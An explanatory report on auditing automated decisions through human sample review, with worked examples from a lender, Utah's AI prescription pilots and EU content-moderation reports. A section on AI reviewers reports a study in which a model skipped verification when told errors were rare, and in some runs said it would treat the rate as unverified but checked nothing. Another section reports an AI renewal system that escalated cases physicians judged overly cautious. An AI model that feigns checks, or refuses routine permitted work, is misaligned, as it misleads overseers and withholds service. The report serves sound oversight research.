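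The weighted version is certain to improve on human labels alone only for large samples, because the lender has to estimate the weight from the same few human labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed this, correcting the inventors' claim that it always improves on them. For data that follow a bell curve, the correlation between AI and human labels must exceed 1/√(n − 2) for the weighted version to help, where n is the number of human labels. That threshold is 0.03 for 1,000 files and 0.14 for a subgroup of 50. Errors are yes-or-no and rare, so a lender would need the paper's more general formula. Using the same labels to set the weight and calculate the interval also tends to make the interval too narrow. The lender can avoid this by setting the weight on one half of the sample, applying it to the other half, and then swapping the halves.

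Rare errors also make it harder for an AI to be useful. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the Rogan-Gladen correction to adjust an AI judge's results for its mistakes, with human labels supplying its detection and false alarm rates. By the paper's formula, if 2% of decisions are wrong, the AI must classify about 98% of both the right and the wrong decisions correctly for this method to work better than using the same labels as an ordinary sample. It needs much less accuracy when about half the decisions are wrong.

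Prediction-powered inference also needs a human-reviewed sample from the month it is correcting. Suppose the AI catches 60% of errors, and the true error rate then triples from 2% to 6%. The share of decisions the AI flags rises from 3.0% to 5.3%. If the lender subtracts last month's correction of 1.0 point, it reports 4.3% instead of the true 6%. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction can handle such a change as long as the AI's detection and false alarm rates stay the same, but a new software fault could easily change those rates.

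### Mistakes that both systems make

An AI reviewer is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. If the lender gives it the income figure the software calculated, it will confirm the decision to refuse the plumber. To catch the error, it needs her original bank statements, and it could still misread them the same way the software did.

Language models share more mistakes than chance would produce. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. A lender therefore can't assume that newer models will be more independent.

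Using a different type of AI doesn't necessarily help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that their errors were also correlated.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

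Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%, 0.5% would pass both models if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.3, about 2.5% would pass both, five times as many.

Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of models from a set of 15, partly by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Buying an AI reviewer from a second supplier gives a lender little protection on its own.

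The lender can find some shared mistakes without human labels by asking each model about two opposite claims, such as "her income meets the minimum" and "her income is below the minimum". If both models accept both claims, they have both made a mistake. If they both reject the true claim and accept the false one, their answers look like ordinary agreement, and the lender can find the mistake only by checking the evidence.

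### An AI reviewer that stops checking

People miss more errors when errors are rare. An AI reviewer may then not check at all, as Lijo (2026) found with Claude Sonnet 5.5 in *Counting the Bandages*. The model reviewed short financial briefs written by another AI. Each brief had nine figures, which the model could check against company filings. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost. Checking all nine figures takes 27 minutes, so a full check is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

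Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, which varied between reviews. In 96% of the 120 reviews, the reviewer checked either every figure or none. At an error rate of 2%, it checked none in about three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked every figure in 54% of reviews, and at 10% or more it always checked every figure.

In another test, 30% of briefs contained an error, but Lijo told the reviewing model that the rate was 3%. The model looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and wrong figures remained in 22.5% of the briefs. When the model had the true rate, no wrong figures remained. Warning it to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it wrote that the rate was unverified but then checked nothing.

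This result comes from one model on one task, and the model was largely following the costs in its instructions. But a lender could give similar instructions without realising the effect. If it tells its AI reviewer that the system is 98% accurate and asks it to save computing costs, the AI may pass files it has barely read. When Lijo gave the reviewer no information about the drafting model, it checked every figure in all 20 briefs. The lender should leave out the expected error rate, require the same checks on every file, and use the log to confirm that the AI opened the bank statements.

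### What the human sample still has to do

The random sample must include decisions that the AI passed, because the errors it missed are among them. In the middle row of the table of margins, people flag five files that the AI passed. Those five represent about 500 wrong decisions a month and suggest that the AI misses about 24% of errors, although the 95% interval runs from 8% to 47%. If the lender cut the sample to 100 files, it would expect to find only two errors in them and would learn almost nothing about what the AI misses.

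Reviewers must also judge these files without seeing the AI's flags. If they saw the flags and agreed with all 31, the correction would be zero. The lender would report an error rate of 3.0% with a margin of only 0.1 points, and the narrow margin would make the wrong figure look very reliable. The same problem can arise less obviously if one AI both prepares the reviewers' evidence and judges the decisions, because if it overlooks a bank account, neither it nor the reviewers will consider that account. For the random sample, reviewers should therefore work from the original documents.

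Prediction-powered inference treats the human labels as correct, so the lender still has to adjust its estimate for the errors its reviewers miss, however many decisions the AI has read.

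## Moving from full review to a sample, and acting on the results

A lender that reviews 400 of its 100,000 monthly decisions is letting software make the other 99,600 alone. With new software it has no evidence to justify that, so organisations often begin with people checking every case and cut back as results come in. They usually go through three stages:

1. prior approval of every case;
2. later review of every case, in which the software acts alone and a person checks each decision within days or weeks;
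3. later review of a sample.

In the second stage, reviewers still read every file, but only after the decision goes out. This provides as much evidence as before but removes a protection, because the plumber would get her refusal before anyone noticed the missing account. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong decision does before someone reverses it. Moving to the third stage, where reviewers read only a sample, also removes most of the evidence, and most wrong decisions will then stand.

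A lender can limit the reviewers' work in the first stage by starting the software on a small share of its applications. If each case takes five minutes, reviewing 1,000 cases before the decisions take effect takes 83 hours. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to the software, is likely to inflate the agreement rate from this stage. The lender can test for this by having someone else decide a random 100 of the 1,000 cases without seeing the earlier decisions.

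### Rules for reviewing less or more

If the lender sets no rule in advance, it will probably cut reviews when they become expensive, whatever the results. Manufacturers and their customers dealt with this problem in acceptance sampling, which means judging a batch of goods by a sample. The international standard ISO 2859-1, which descends from tables the US military used in the Second World War, has three levels of inspection and rules for switching between them.

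Buyers start with normal inspection. If two out of five consecutive batches fail, they switch to tightened inspection, which usually keeps the same sample size but allows fewer defects. They return to normal inspection after five batches in a row pass. If five batches fail under tightened inspection, buyers stop deliveries until the supplier has fixed the problem. Buyers can use reduced inspection, with a sample about two-fifths of the normal size, after a long run of good results if production is steady and whoever is responsible approves. They must stop using it if a single batch fails.

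A lender could adapt these rules by treating each month as a batch:

| Level | Files a month | The month passes with | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 400 | 12 errors or fewer | Tightened after two failures in five months; reduced after ten passes in a row, if the software hasn't changed |
| Tightened | 400 | 10 errors or fewer | Normal after five passes in a row; prior approval after five failures |
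| Reduced | 160 | 6 errors or fewer | Normal after one failure |

If the true error rate is 2% and reviewers catch every error, a month under normal review fails about 6% of the time by chance. The chance of two failures in a given five months is about 3%. If the error rate doubles to 4%, a month fails 81% of the time, so the lender will probably switch to tightened review within two or three months. Reduced review saves 80 hours a month, but under it a month fails only 46% of the time if the error rate doubles.

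A lender cannot send back a month of loan decisions as a buyer would a bad batch, because the decisions have already taken effect. If a month's sample fails, the lender should also look for the cause and correct past decisions. If the errors are concentrated in one kind of case, such as self-employed applicants, the lender can return only those cases to prior approval.

Harold Dodge, one of the Bell engineers who developed acceptance sampling, published a plan in 1943 for switching between full checks and sampling. Inspectors check every item until a set number in a row are good, then check a random fraction. As soon as they find a defect, they go back to checking everything. Suppose the lender requires 100 correct decisions in a row and then has staff check one decision in 20 at random. If 0.5% of decisions are wrong, staff check about 8% of them overall. If 2% are wrong, they check about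 28%, and if 10% are wrong, they check nearly all of them.

The plan adjusts to the software's quality without anyone having to estimate it, but it depends on attentive reviewers. At an error rate of 2%, staff check 15% of decisions instead of 28% if reviewers catch only 60% of errors, because missed errors are counted as correct decisions. The lender would also have to return to full checks after every minor error. It could instead apply the plan only to serious errors and use the monthly rules for the rest.

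### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Since January 2026, Utah has let an AI system run by the health technology company Doctronic handle prescription renewals, under an agreement that includes all three stages. A patient proves her identity online and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system checks a national database of dispensed medicines, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in her health. It can recommend a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the request to a physician. It can't start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

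The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title, sets out three stages of physician review. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every renewal decision before the prescription goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after the prescription has been sent. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month, and Doctronic analyses escalated cases every quarter.

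Other accounts of these stages differ. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) puts the first stage at 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a check of 10% of cases, though the agreement requires review of every case.

The state has also changed the first threshold. Each group of medications now advances separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office must still approve each move. If the groups match the agreement's drug classes, which number at least nine, physicians will have to approve more than 2,000 prescriptions before the whole list reaches the second stage. This is an improvement, because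 250 blood pressure renewals are poor evidence of how well the system renews antidepressants.

Utah has since authorised other pilots with clearer conditions. Legion Health renews psychiatric medicines, and the Utah Department of Commerce published the pass marks for that pilot. Nolla Health's system issues first prescriptions for acne, under conditions the company described publicly in October (ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026)).

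| Pilot | Approved in advance | All reviewed afterwards | Then sampled | Condition for advancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, as signed | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | Named benchmarks without pass marks |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients, by two physicians | Up to 500 patients | 10% a month | 95% agreement, no serious adverse events and written state approval |

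A numerical pass mark is better than none, but 250 cases can't reliably separate good systems from slightly worse ones. For its agreement rate to exceed 98%, Legion can have at most four disagreements. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would still pass about one time in eight, and one with a true rate of 99% would fail about one time in nine.

The pilots also differ in their rules for returning to full review. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a severe adverse event in the pilots run by Nolla and a physical therapy company pauses the AI's independent decisions and brings back physician review of every case. The signed Doctronic agreement has no such rule, although the office can end the pilot at any time.

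#### What the early results can support

In May 2026, while physicians were still approving every renewal, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate.

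The AI escalated the other 28%, and physicians judged 31% of these escalations, or about 9% of all requests, overly cautious. In a results sheet quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), the state called such overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

Neither that post nor Fierce Healthcare's article gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 250 requests, the AI recommended about 180 renewals. First reviewers questioned about 16 of these, and second reviewers agreed with the AI on about 11 of those, leaving about five that neither reviewer supported. The 95% confidence interval for five in 180 runs from 0.9% to 6.4%.

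The 97% is a generous measure because only recommendations that the first physician questioned got a second look, which could only raise the agreement rate. Nobody reports how often a second physician would have objected to the renewals that the first one accepted. The states' SNAP committees biased their error rates in the same way. For comparison with other pilots, 91% is the fairer figure, and it would miss both Legion's and Nolla's pass marks. (The pilots may not count agreement in exactly the same way.)

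Second physicians upheld about a third of the first physicians' objections. They would have upheld only about 9% if the objections had been random, so many of the contested renewals probably did need more information.

Physicians judged the renewals on the information the AI had collected. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that the dispensing database doesn't reliably contain recent laboratory results, hospital notes or new diagnoses. A physician can't object to a renewal because of a poor kidney test result that neither she nor the AI has seen. The office noted that many ordinary renewals rely on records that are just as incomplete. That is a fair point about whether the service is acceptable, but it doesn't make physicians' agreement with the AI better evidence that the renewals were safe.

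None of the published results points to serious harm. After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and the physicians as posing anywhere from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk" (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). But physicians had approved every prescription, so the absence of incidents reflects the work of both the AI and the physicians. The ratings also cover only disagreements, so they leave out any mistake that both missed.

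If reviewers find no serious errors in 250 cases, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the serious error rate is still about 1.2%, or 120 in every 10,000 renewals. Another 1,000 cases without a serious error would lower the limit to 0.24%. These limits assume the cases are independent, but one of Doctronic's founders says many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If the AI misses a patient's kidney disease, it may make the same mistake on each of that patient's prescriptions.

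#### The dispute over the next stage

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

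The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a licensed physician still checked every renewal. They promised to require consistent safety before moving to the second stage, and invited the board to examine the data with them. The board's chair, Alan Smith, later criticized how the board had been treated: "And no, you don’t have a say in it" (ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026)).

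The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to the board in June that agreement between the AI and physicians does not by itself show that the tool is safe to use alone. It wanted independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the AI misses important problems or works less well for underserved patients. The college was also worried about automation bias and about who would be liable for harm.

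The state's answer reasonably defends the first stage, provided the physicians check carefully. It is much weaker for the later stages, where a mistake by the AI can reach the patient before a physician sees it. To define "consistent safety", the state would need to specify a number of cases and a maximum error rate, and its reply includes neither. A blind review by outside physicians with access to full medical records would address much of the college's objection. But it would be slower and more expensive, and patients who can't easily see a doctor would wait longer for any benefit the service offers.

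*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the State of Utah prepared for the board, reports that the state started an independent evaluation and that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This comparison is sensible where no certain answer exists, but the slides give no figures for either rate of agreement.

After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs, the office proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. It also wanted patients on certain blood thinners to answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, with a physician taking over if they answered yes to any of them. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache medicine. The office also objected to terms of service in which Doctronic disclaimed liability for malpractice.

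In its memorandum, the office attributes the concerns about drugs to public comments and mentions no errors found by reviewers. Case review is poorly suited to finding this kind of problem, because a physician can agree that a flecainide renewal follows the protocol even if the protocol should never have allowed it.

In July 2026 physicians were still reviewing every order, though the company expected to move to automatic renewals soon. The agreement's first term ended in October. The state's FAQ, which already covers the Nolla pilot, treats an extension as undecided. It reports no results from the independent evaluation and does not say that any group of Doctronic's medications has reached the second stage.

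### What to do after finding an error

Once the lender has offered the plumber her loan, it has to find out why the software refused her. Engineers can run her application through the same software version and change one thing at a time. If they merge the two bank statements into one file and the software approves her, they have probably found the cause. Software that uses a language model may give different answers to the same application, so they should run each version of the application several times.

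Next, staff look for other applicants with the same problem. This can be hard because the log records only the data the software used. It shows one account for the plumber, so a search for applicants with two accounts would miss others in the same position. Staff could instead search for refusals where the income on the application form is well above the software's figure, or where the statements show transfers to another account in the applicant's name.

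Suppose this search returns 700 of the month's 20,000 refusals. Re-deciding them takes about 233 hours, and staff find that 280 were wrong. They should also check whether the search missed anyone. If they read a random 300 of the other 19,300 refusals and find none with this fault, there could still be up to about 190 more, by the rule of three. The search should go back to the date when the fault first appeared. The lender can find that date only if it logged every software version.

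A fault can also produce wrong approvals. The lender can't usually take back a loan it has already paid out, but it can contact borrowers who may struggle to repay and offer them help early.

Before deploying a fix, engineers should test it on the 280 wrong refusals and on a larger set of files that the old version decided correctly. A fix that adds up all of an applicant's accounts might count transfers between them as income and cause the system to approve people who can't afford their loans.

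The monthly error rate is too imprecise to show whether the repair worked. If the repair prevents 280 of 2,000 errors, the expected number in a sample of 400 falls from 8 to 6.9, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. The lender should draw a fresh sample of new applicants with more than one account. If reviewers read 300 of those files and don't find the fault, it probably affects fewer than 1% of such applicants.

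### When to treat a bad month as a warning

In 1924 Walter Shewhart, also at Bell, devised the control chart to help factories tell chance variation from a real problem. Each month the lender plots the number of errors it found and compares it with an upper limit, usually three standard deviations (sigma) above the average:

limit = np + 3√(np(1 − p)) = 8 + 3 × 2.8 = 16.4

Here n is 400 files and p is the usual error rate of 2%, so the alarm goes off at 17 errors. False alarms happen only about once every 25 years, but the alarm often misses real increases. If the error rate doubles to 4%, the lender should expect 16 errors in a sample, and it will find fewer than 17 in 57% of months. There is an 18% chance that a doubling lasts three months without triggering the alarm, and in that time the software makes 6,000 more errors than usual.

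The lender could pool three months of files. With 1,200 files, the limit is 39 errors, and the chance of missing a doubling of the error rate that lasts the whole quarter falls to about 8%, but the lender may not detect it until the end of the quarter. It could instead review 1,200 files every month, which would take 400 hours a month.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, detects small but lasting increases with the same 400 files. Each month the lender adds the number of errors above a reference value, here 10, to a running total:

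new total = old total + errors this month − 10

If the total would fall below zero, the lender sets it to zero. An alarm goes off when the total reaches 10. Suppose reviewers find 12, 13, 11 and 14 errors in four successive months. Each count is below 17, but the running total rises from 2 to 5, 6 and then 10, so the lender investigates.

| Chart | False alarms at 2% | Average wait if the rate rises to 3% | Average wait if it rises to 4% |
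|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly limit of 17 errors | One in about 25 years | 10 months | 2.3 months |
| Cumulative sum | One in about 30 years | 5 months | 2.3 months |

The cumulative chart halves the wait for the smaller increase but doesn't detect a doubling any sooner. To detect a doubling sooner with 400 files, the lender has to accept more false alarms. Under the rules for normal review, a month fails at 13 errors. That threshold detects a doubling in 81% of months but gives a false alarm about every 16 months. This is probably worthwhile, since a false alarm leads only to some extra checking. The lender could draw another 400 files whenever it finds 13 to 16 errors, and start looking for a fault immediately if it finds 17 or more.

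The number of confirmed errors can also rise because reviewers have improved. If their detection rate goes from 60% to 80%, they will confirm about 6.4 errors a month instead of 4.8, even if the software is no worse. Before concluding that the software has got worse, the lender should check how many seeded errors the reviewers caught recently.

### Starting again after a model change

A baseline from an old model doesn't apply to a new one. If the lender replaces its model in June, the reviews up to May cover a system that no longer makes decisions. The lender should start a new chart and keep reviewing at the normal level or above until it has several months of results. The same applies to a new version of a language model from an outside supplier, a change to its instructions or a new source of income data. When two versions run in the same month, the lender should sample each one separately.

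It can compare the two versions before the switch by running the new one on last month's applications without putting its decisions into effect. Suppose the two versions disagree on 1,500 of the 100,000 applications. Reviewers decide a random 300 of these blind, and find the new version right in 200 and the old one right in 100. The new version would then have made about 500 fewer errors, with a margin of about 160 either way. Comparing two ordinary monthly samples of 400 would give a margin of more than 1,900.

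This comparison doesn't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the lender still needs a random sample to estimate the new error rate.

Utah may soon face this problem. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications, because physicians judged many escalations overly cautious. The new version would approve some requests that the old one sent to a physician. The 91% agreement rate covers only renewals that the old version recommended, so it is not evidence about these additional approvals. If Doctronic tunes the system, physicians should go back to approving at least the requests that the old version would have escalated.

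## Explaining a system's behaviour to a regulator from review results

A regulator who asks a lender to explain its loan software may want to know any of five things:

- how often the software is wrong;
- which applicants it gets wrong;
- what kinds of mistake it makes;
- why it refused one particular applicant;
- what the lender did about the errors it found.

A sample review helps with all of these except the fourth. The reviewer who found the plumber's second account can explain why she should have got the loan, but he read only her file, so he can't explain why the software refused her.

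When the reviewer and the software reach the same decision, it is easy to overlook that their reasons may differ. Suppose the software misses an applicant's second account and refuses him a loan for low income, while the reviewer refuses him because of a recent bankruptcy. If the lender tells the regulator that the software refused him because of the bankruptcy, it is presenting the reviewer's reason as the software's, and the software's failure to count the second account stays hidden.

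If the software uses a language model, asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve the problem. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) warn in *Managing explanations* that the reasoning such a model writes out may not reflect how it reached its answer. They wrote the paper for the Financial Stability Institute, an arm of the Bank for International Settlements that advises financial supervisors.

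### Six types of explanation

In *What goes into an explanation?*, the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, distinguish six types of explanation. Their advice is mainly about explaining decisions to the people affected, but it also covers auditors and outside reviewers.

| Type | What it explains | What a sample review adds |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Why the system reached its decision | Almost nothing. It shows where a decision departs from the lending policy, but not why |
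| Responsibility | Who runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review | The names of those who review, adjudicate and act on the results |
| Data | What data the system used | Whether those data were correct and complete in the reviewed cases |
| Fairness | Whether the system treats people equitably | Error rates for different groups |
| Safety and performance | How accurate and reliable the system is | The error rate, with its interval |
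| Impact | What the decisions do to people and society | How badly the errors in the sample hurt applicants |

Each type has a process side, about how the organisation designs and runs the system, and an outcome side, about one decision. A sample review mostly supports the process side. The plumber learns very little about her own refusal from hearing that the software is wrong 2% of the time.

According to SCL's *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020), the guidance dates from May 2020 and is not a statutory code. The ICO is reviewing it because of the 2025 Act. The guidance's advice to show the uncertainty of performance figures, for instance with confidence intervals, is still sound.

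### Turning errors into a description of behaviour

Suppose the lender reviews 1,200 randomly chosen refusals over three months and confirms that 36 were wrong. To describe how the software fails, the lender first gives each error a code for its cause. The code should identify the step that went wrong, such as reading the documents or applying a rule, and not just repeat the software's stated reason for the refusal, such as "income too low". Two people should code the errors separately and compare their answers, and they need a code for "cause unknown" so that they don't have to guess.

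| Cause of the wrong refusal | Errors |
|---|---|
| The software missed one of the applicant's accounts | 11 |
| It misread a figure in a document | 8 |
| It applied a policy rule wrongly | 7 |
| An outside supplier sent wrong data | 5 |
| Unknown | 5 |

These counts depend on what reviewers notice. If they catch 90% of misread figures but only 30% of wrongly applied rules, the eight misread figures they found imply about nine in the sample, and the seven wrongly applied rules imply about 23. Wrongly applied rules would then be the more common error, although they come lower in the table.

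#### Comparing groups

Of the 1,200 refusals, 240 went to self-employed people, and 15 of those (6.3%) were wrong, compared with 21 of the other 960 (2.2%). The gap is about four percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly one to eight, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

The missed accounts help to explain the gap, because nine of the 11 belonged to self-employed applicants. Without that fault, six of the 240 refusals of self-employed applicants would have been wrong (2.5%), compared with 19 of 960 for everyone else (2.0%).

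The lender should also state what each rate is a share of. If the software wrongly refuses 1,000 people a month, that is 5% of its 20,000 refusals but 1.25% of the 80,000 applicants who qualified. The share of refusals that were wrong can be the same for two groups even if qualified people in one group are much more likely to be refused. The lender may not hold the data for some comparisons, such as those between ethnic groups.

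#### Changing one input

The group comparison suggests that the software misses accounts, but it doesn't rule out that the software also marks people down for being self-employed. Engineers can test this on a copy of the system by changing one thing in a file and running the case again.

They might take 200 approved applicants who are employees with a single account, and run each file in three versions:

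| Version of the file | Refusals out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2 |
| Same income, split between two accounts | 58 |
| "Employee" changed to "self-employed" | 3 |

The unchanged files show how much the software's answers vary on their own. Splitting the income causes many refusals, while changing the job label has no clear effect. The lender can now tell the regulator that its software often refuses qualified people whose income goes into two accounts. This is much more useful than saying "self-employed applicants have a higher error rate", because it points to what needs fixing.

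The ICO suggests a similar fairness check, which tests whether someone with similar characteristics but a different ethnicity or gender would get the same decision. This can give false reassurance, because if engineers change only the gender field, the software may still respond to a first name or shopping habit associated with women. Some changes also produce files that no real applicant would send, such as an employee's application with a folder of customer invoices.

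### What logs and attribution methods add

The decision log shows only one account for the plumber, although her application included statements for two. This is strong evidence of where the process failed, and a reviewer with only her documents would not have it. If a language model read the statements, the log should keep the exact text it received and its output, because running the model again may not reproduce the mistake.

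Feature-attribution methods estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs, so it might attribute most of a low credit score to income. LIME makes small changes to a case, runs the model on the altered versions and fits a simpler model to the results. Counterfactual methods search for the smallest change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision.

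All three could describe the scoring model accurately and still mislead the plumber. SHAP might show that low income was the main reason for her refusal. A counterfactual explanation might be that she would have got the loan if her income had been £9,000 higher, when her real income was already that high. Both start from the income figure the software had extracted, so neither can show that the figure was wrong.

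Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list further weaknesses of explanations. An explanation may not match what the model did, and a small change in the input can produce a very different explanation. There is no generally accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct or complete, and misleading ones can look plausible. People can also draw the wrong conclusion from accurate explanations, as many participants did in the FCA's credit experiment.

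Attribution is still an easy way to find things to test. If SHAP gives a lot of weight to an applicant's postcode, engineers can change the postcode in a few hundred files and see how many decisions change.

### Accepting other safeguards when a model can't be explained

Supervisors generally expect banks to be able to explain the models they use for critical activities. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest relaxing this standard for some complex models that fall short of it, provided they perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones and the shortfall in explainability is limited. The supervisor would also consider how risky the use is.

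In return, the bank would accept extra safeguards. These could include continuous monitoring, stricter data management, human oversight and frequent tests of whether the model gives stable results, with some of the tests run by outsiders. Automatic circuit breakers could stop the model in extreme situations. The bank would need to be ready to withdraw the model quickly where errors could seriously harm customers or the bank itself.

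The case for this exchange is that a ban also does harm. If a simple model wrongly refuses 1,500 people a month and a complex one wrongly refuses 1,000, requiring the simple one denies 500 more people a month loans they qualify for. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that a ban could keep banks and insurers from managing risks well and improving their service.

One objection is that a model with a better average can be worse for a small group, and a monthly sample may contain too few of its members for monitoring to detect this. The paper notes that biases are more likely to go undetected in complex models. It also cites the view of Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute that complex models are not always more accurate. Some authorities are stricter, such as the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, which requires firms to fully understand a third-party model before treating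 it as fit for purpose.

The condition that the gap be "limited" is also hard to apply. If there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct, a supervisor can't easily tell a small gap from a large one. And if reviewers miss 40% of errors, human oversight is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

A sample review could supply much of the evidence for such an exchange, especially for refusals, where no repayment record can show that the complex model does better. But it can't replace the reasons a lender owes an individual applicant. It seems sensible for a supervisor to accept good error data in place of a full account of how the model works, as long as the lender can still tell the applicant what information it used and how to contest the result. The paper is a proposal and does not bind any supervisor.

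### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The reporting duty in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has produced the largest public collection of error rates for automated decisions. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) points out that the law doesn't specify which items to measure accuracy on or whose judgement to treat as correct.

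The European Commission has since introduced common templates, which ask for three figures:

- accuracy, the share of all checked items that the software handled correctly;
- precision, the share of the items it flagged that really broke the rules;
- recall, the share of rule-breaking items that it flagged.

For a lender whose software "flags" people by refusing them, 2,000 errors in 100,000 decisions give an accuracy of 98%. Precision and recall are both 95%. (It is easy to mix these up. The ICO's guidance gives the example of "maximising precision to reduce the risk of false negatives", but precision concerns false positives.)

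The first reports to use the templates cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected eight platforms' figures in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. The first three rows below are theirs, and the last follows from them.

| | TikTok | YouTube, excluding ads |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.8% | 98.9% |
| Precision | 97.6% | 86.4% |
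| Recall | 93.8% | 0.15% |
| Implied share of checked items that broke the rules | About 96% | About 1% |

YouTube has the higher accuracy, but software that flagged nothing at all would score the same 98.9% if only 1.1% of the checked items broke the rules. TikTok's figures fit together only if nearly everything in its set broke the rules. With A for accuracy, P for precision and R for recall, the implied share is:

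share = (1 − A) / ((1 − R) + R × (1 − P) / P)

The formula assumes that a platform measured all three figures on the same items, which may not be true. Snapchat reported an accuracy of 84%, a precision of 94% and a recall of 95%, for which the formula gives a share of about 145%. A share can't exceed 100%, so those figures can't all describe the same set of items.

#### What the two platforms count as an error

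TikTok, quoted by Social Media Today, reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". This precision figure is the share of automated decisions that a later check upheld. An error here is an automated action that the check did not uphold, so harmful videos that nobody removed don't affect the figure.

TikTok seems to use "recall" in a narrower sense than usual. The company also reported that its software acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, the same figure as its recall. If the two are the same statistic, a "miss" is a violation that TikTok's staff handled instead of its software, and violations that nobody found aren't counted.

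YouTube's recall probably rests on some other count. Otherwise its software misses nearly everything, which is hard to reconcile with the almost 30 million moderation actions that YouTube reported taking on its own initiative, most of them presumably with the help of software. YouTube reported its recall for advertisements separately, at 99.96%. A reader can't rank the two companies without knowing which items each one checked and who judged them. Both companies also broke their results down by country, although the rules ask for a breakdown by language.

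Even one platform's figures may not be comparable over time. TikTok (2025) reported removing around 27.8 million pieces of content in the first half of 2025. It reported about 112 million for the second half, but this total included comments for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. In August 2026, TikTok reported around 104 million for the following six months.

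#### Appeals as an error rate

Some platforms have used appeals to measure errors. An earlier report, X's *DSA Transparency Report*, gives the number of appeals and the number that succeeded as the "possible rate of error". X also had people check a test sample item by item before launching an algorithm. This is closer to a sample review, but it measures the software only before launch.

A reversal rate depends heavily on the denominator chosen. In 2025, Snapchat's owner, Snap, took action 61,774 times over suspected child abuse imagery found by scanning EU users' content, as its *Avrupa Birliği* (2026) reports. Users appealed 12,246 of these actions and won 1,012 times, which is 8.3% of appeals but 1.6% of all actions. Neither figure is an error rate, because not everyone appeals and Snap also counts reversals of decisions that were right under a policy it has since changed.

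Appeals results can make the same company look much worse. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, examined more than 1,400 refusals to take down reported hate speech. It overturned 70% of them, and 83% of TikTok's, according to Courthouse News. The 83% is compatible with TikTok's 97.6% because it covers disputed decisions to leave content up, while the 97.6% covers automated enforcement.

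#### Checking the totals

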